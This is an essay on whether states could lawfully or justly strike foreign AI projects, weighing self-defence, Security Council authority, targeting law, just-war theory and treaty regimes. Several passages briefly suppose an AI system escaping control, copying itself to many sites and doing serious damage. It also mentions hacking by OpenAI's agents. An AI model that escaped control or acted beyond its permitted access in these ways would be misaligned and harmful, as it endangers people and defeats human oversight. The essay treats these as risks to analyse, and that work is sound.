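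The UN Charter allows force in self-defence and when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take that phrase literally, but many governments accept that a state may also act when an attack is about to happen.

Lawyers usually take the tests of necessity and imminence from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the boat. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the attack also had to be reasonable and not excessive.

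A strike on an AI project that has harmed no one would fail both the literal reading and the *Caroline* test. Nobody has attacked or is about to, and a government that had watched a rival's training run for months would have had time to deliberate. More fundamentally, self-defence is a response to an attack, and a loss of control would be an accident that also harmed the developer's own country. A bid for dominance is closer to an attack, but building a powerful technology is not itself an attack. If it were, any state could lawfully have bombed the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programme.

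Israel defended the Osirak raid as self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a violation of the Charter. The precedent Yudkowsky cites therefore counts against him legally. But few governments protested about Israel's 2007 raid on Syria, so states don't always enforce the rule.

The legal plea of necessity fits accidents better. A state can sometimes excuse a breach of its obligations by showing that it had no other way to avert a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 British aircraft bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground outside British waters and was leaking oil towards Cornwall, and no government protested. But the tanker was an abandoned wreck at sea, and necessity does not excuse aggression against another state.

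A strike would be easier to defend if an AI system had already escaped and was doing serious damage abroad. The United States and some other governments hold that a victim may act on another state's territory if that state cannot or will not stop an attack coming from it, though others reject this. The damage would also have to amount to an armed attack, and the hacking by OpenAI's agents fell far short of that. By the time the damage was that serious, copies of the system might be running in many places, so a strike would be less likely to work even though the legal case for it was stronger.

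### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council can act before an armed attack occurs. Article 39 of the UN Charter lets it act on any "threat to the peace", and Article 42 lets it authorise force. It could decide that a project which might kill everyone was such a threat.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. A permanent member must abstain from some votes on settling its own disputes peacefully, but it can vote on the use of force, even against itself. The Council could therefore authorise a strike on North Korea, the country in Yudkowsky's example, but China or the United States would veto a strike on itself.

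### When a data centre is a military target

A strike between countries at peace would start an armed conflict, and the law of armed conflict would then apply to both sides, whichever was in the right. An attacker may aim only at military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, explains that a data centre is a military objective if its current or planned use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

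A data centre that analyses military intelligence or runs AI for the armed forces would qualify as a military objective. A data centre would not qualify merely because its owner has a contract with the armed forces or because it once trained a model that soldiers now use. The American military's manual defines a definite advantage as concrete rather than "merely hypothetical or speculative".

A data centre that sorts satellite images for an army is a lawful target in wartime, but one training a superintelligence with no military use is probably a civilian object, however dangerous the training may be. Many leading technology companies also work for armed forces, but a particular building must itself serve the military to be a lawful target. The Intercept (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it suggests that server farms may now have the same status as factories that build bombs and warplanes.

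The attacker must also establish before firing that the building is a military target and, if in doubt, must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television claimed that Iran had struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting its enemies, which does not justify an attack. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports Iran's argument that the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The security researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (*Data centres are the new target in modern warfare*, 2026) that the site was very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. The Just Security analysis reached no verdict because no public evidence showed whether any military used the sites.

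Even if a data centre is a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes the loss of civilian servers in a building the military also uses. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as military, so they do not count the loss. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts it, and would require the attacker to use a narrower method, such as a cyberattack, if feasible. But Hickey and colleagues point out that software may be all that separates military from civilian data on the same machines.

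On either view, an attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, such as those caused by a hospital losing its records. Inconvenience does not count, so losing access to a bank account matters only if it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. If the military data is backed up elsewhere, destroying one building brings little advantage and can justify little civilian harm. The same reasoning applies to an AI model with copies in several cities.

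Preventing human extinction is not a military advantage in the usual sense, so the main reason for the strike might not count in this calculation. Few people would want a rule that excluded everyone's survival, but a government that set the rule aside for that reason would be acting on moral rather than legal grounds.

### Walzer's sufficient threat

Some philosophers find the *Caroline* test too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argues that a state may strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat". The opponent must clearly intend to do harm and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must greatly increase the danger.

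Walzer's main example is the Six-Day War of 1967. He considers Israel's first strike clearly legitimate, although he thinks Egypt probably did not plan to attack first. Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser had announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel also depended on reservists, whom it could not keep in uniform for long, while Egypt's regular army could stay on the border indefinitely.

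If the warnings about AI are right, waiting greatly increases the danger, and training the system might count as preparation. But developers who lose control of a system never intended to hurt anyone. Walzer also denies that fear alone justifies an attack, or that an ordinary arms race is a sufficient threat unless one side breaks a limit that both had accepted, formally or tacitly. He rejects purely preventive war partly because it kills soldiers who were doing nothing threatening, and this objection is stronger for engineers in a data centre, who are not soldiers.

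### Luban's case against a general licence

Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He rejects a general rule that a state may attack whenever fighting now looks better than fighting later. Even if every government were honest, the rule would allow far more wars, based on predictions that reasonable people dispute and frightened people judge badly. It would also make rivals more dangerous to each other, because each would know that the other might lawfully attack and so would have a reason to attack first. A rule that let the United States bomb Chinese data centres would also let China bomb American ones.

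Luban makes an exception for rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to threaten others. He would allow only the threatened state to strike. In such cases he would measure imminence by probability instead of time, and he suggests 80 per cent as a possible threshold.

However, Luban would not let a government reach the threshold by adding up many years of small risks. A 10 per cent yearly chance of attack adds up to 80 per cent in just over fifteen years, but Luban thinks the word "imminent" would lose its meaning if it covered that attack. A risk of 1 per cent a year, roughly the lowest that Hubinger's estimate of AI risk allows, would take 160 years to reach 80 per cent. Luban wants evidence of what the opponent intends, and adding up yearly risks does not provide it.

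Of Luban's restrictions, the most important for AI is that the threat must come from the target's intentions. Otherwise, he argues, a state that released large amounts of greenhouse gases would be a legitimate target. Losing control of AI is more like pollution than invasion, so his exception does not cover a careless developer. A bid for dominance is intentional, but Luban also rules out preventive war over economic interests, because allowing it would justify Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. His exception might cover a rogue state that was building AI weapons to attack its neighbours.

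One objection is that an accident can kill people as surely as an attack, and Luban accepts that the source of a deadly threat makes no difference to its victims. He restricts the exception because a wider one would allow too many wars. That reason is weaker against a rule that applied only to near-certain human extinction, because such a rule would allow very few wars. But governments would have to agree on which projects were nearly certain to cause extinction, and AI experts disagree about that.

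### Accountability before and after a strike

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) would allow preventive force under rules that hold governments responsible for what they claim. A state that wanted to strike would make a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. The reviewers would check whether its claims had been accurate and its actions proportionate. States that had wrongly opposed a strike could face sanctions too. If the Council blocked the proposal, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

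Having to show other governments the evidence would help in the case of AI, since they might spot a mistake like the misidentified cargo on the Chinese ship. The review afterwards would work less well, because investigators could find out how large the project was and whether its developers had skipped safety tests, but not whether the finished system would have escaped. If states blocked a strike that was needed, there might be nobody left to punish them. China would also be unlikely to regard a coalition of democracies as impartial, so the coalition's approval would do little to reduce the risk of retaliation.

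### Last resort, proportionality and chance of success

Theories of just war also require that force be a last resort, do less harm than it prevents and have a reasonable chance of success.

**Last resort.** Walzer prefers measures short of war whenever they could work nearly as well, though he doesn't set how long they must be tried. A government worried about AI would first have to try talks, inspections and limits on chips. If it feared that people would lose control of AI, it could not call bombing a rival's laboratory a last resort while its own companies were training equally dangerous systems.

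Proportionality is the easiest test for Yudkowsky to pass, because almost any harm is smaller than near-certain extinction. It is much harder to pass if the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, since the harm would include famine deaths in countries that had no part in the dispute.

A strike would probably fail the test of success against a leading AI power, which could carry on with copied models and spare data centres, but it might pass against a single project in a country that could not replace its chips.

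### When waiting removes the last chance

The best argument against requiring imminence is that imminence matters only as a sign that nothing else will work. If a prisoner's guards plan to kill her on Friday and her only chance to escape is on Monday, she may fight her way out on Monday and need not wait until the guards raise their guns. The Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, applies similar reasoning to states, allowing them to act in the last feasible window of opportunity. With AI, that window might close when the developer copies a finished model to other sites, long before the model harms anyone.

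The philosopher Dipert (2006) argues that the morality of pre-emptive and preventive war depends on how well the attacker can justify its beliefs about the threat. An early strike based on excellent evidence could therefore be more defensible than a late one based on poor evidence.

But the prisoner knows what her guards are planning, and the Tallinn Manual likewise requires that the opponent be clearly committed to an attack. Comparable evidence is missing in the case of AI. Troops massing on a border are evidence both that an attack is coming and that time is short. A government that drops the imminence requirement needs equally good evidence of the threat from another source.

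Without it, the last-chance argument could justify almost any war, as Iraq showed. The American security strategy of September 2002, which the philosopher Lango quotes, reserved the right to act first against "a sufficient threat", which is Walzer's phrase without his conditions. In October 2002 President Bush said the United States could not wait for "the smoking gun" because it might be a mushroom cloud. American intelligence agencies reported that month, with high confidence, that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes and expanding some of them.

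The formal legal case for invading Iraq relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions about disarming the country, while the public case was about prevention. United Nations inspectors in Iraq wanted more time, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. They found no active nuclear weapons programme and no chemical or biological stockpiles, as The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) recounts.

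The evidence about Iraq was in some ways better than the evidence about superintelligence. Iraq had made and used chemical weapons, and inspectors knew what to look for, yet the intelligence was still wrong. Luban adds that any new Iraqi weapons would more likely have threatened Iran or Israel than the United States, so only those two countries might have had a case for preventive war. People discovered the mistake because they could search Iraq afterwards, but a mistaken strike on an AI project might never be exposed.

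One false alarm doesn't show that the next will be false too. Advocates of prevention point to the 1930s, when Britain and France might have stopped Hitler early, and Luban agrees that an attack on Nazi Germany before 1938 could have been justified. But Hitler had given public evidence of his intentions by praising aggression in print, building up his army and sending troops into the Rhineland. A secret estimate of an AI system's future behaviour cannot provide comparable evidence.

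The American Interest predicted that the failure in Iraq would all but rule out more wars of this kind. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran since 2025 suggest that governments learned less from Iraq than expected.

### Strikes under a treaty

A treaty could provide some of the evidence and consent that a strike by one state would lack. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law should cover disruptive military technologies while countries are still developing them. An agreed limit on training would apply the law to AI at that stage. A country that secretly broke the limit would also meet Walzer's condition for treating an arms build-up as a threat, though he would still look for an intention to do harm.

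| Strike | Legal basis | Moral position |
|---|---|---|
| By one state on its own judgment | None without an actual or imminent armed attack | The attacker judges its own case |
| By treaty members on a member that broke the limits | Consent in advance, which may not be enough | The target accepted the rule and broke it |
| By treaty members on a state that refused to join | None from the treaty | The target had a warning but never agreed |
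| With Security Council authorisation | Clear | Others have examined the case, though they may be wrong |

Under Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would accept in advance that others might use force against them. But a government might no longer consent by the time of a strike, and obligations under the UN Charter override other treaties. Similarly, the African Union's founding treaty allows it to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, but lawyers disagree about whether it could use force to do so without the Security Council's authorization. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane consider using advance agreements to supplement the Council.

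A treaty does not bind a state that refused to join. Members could promise one another not to call the strike aggression, but the target would keep its right of self-defence.

The draft treats states that leave much like states that never joined. A member could withdraw with a year's notice if it gave up its large chip clusters, but other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and they did not involve bombing. The draft also cites Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran, which show that states sometimes sabotage or bomb other states' nuclear programs but do not show that doing so is lawful.

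The United States and China, which would lead the treaty, can both veto Security Council resolutions. If they agreed that a third country's project threatened everyone, they could ask the Council to authorise a strike, which would be lawful if they won enough votes and no other permanent member vetoed it. If the project were in China or the United States, the Council could not authorise a strike over that country's veto, and a state that attacked before the project had harmed anyone would almost certainly break the law.
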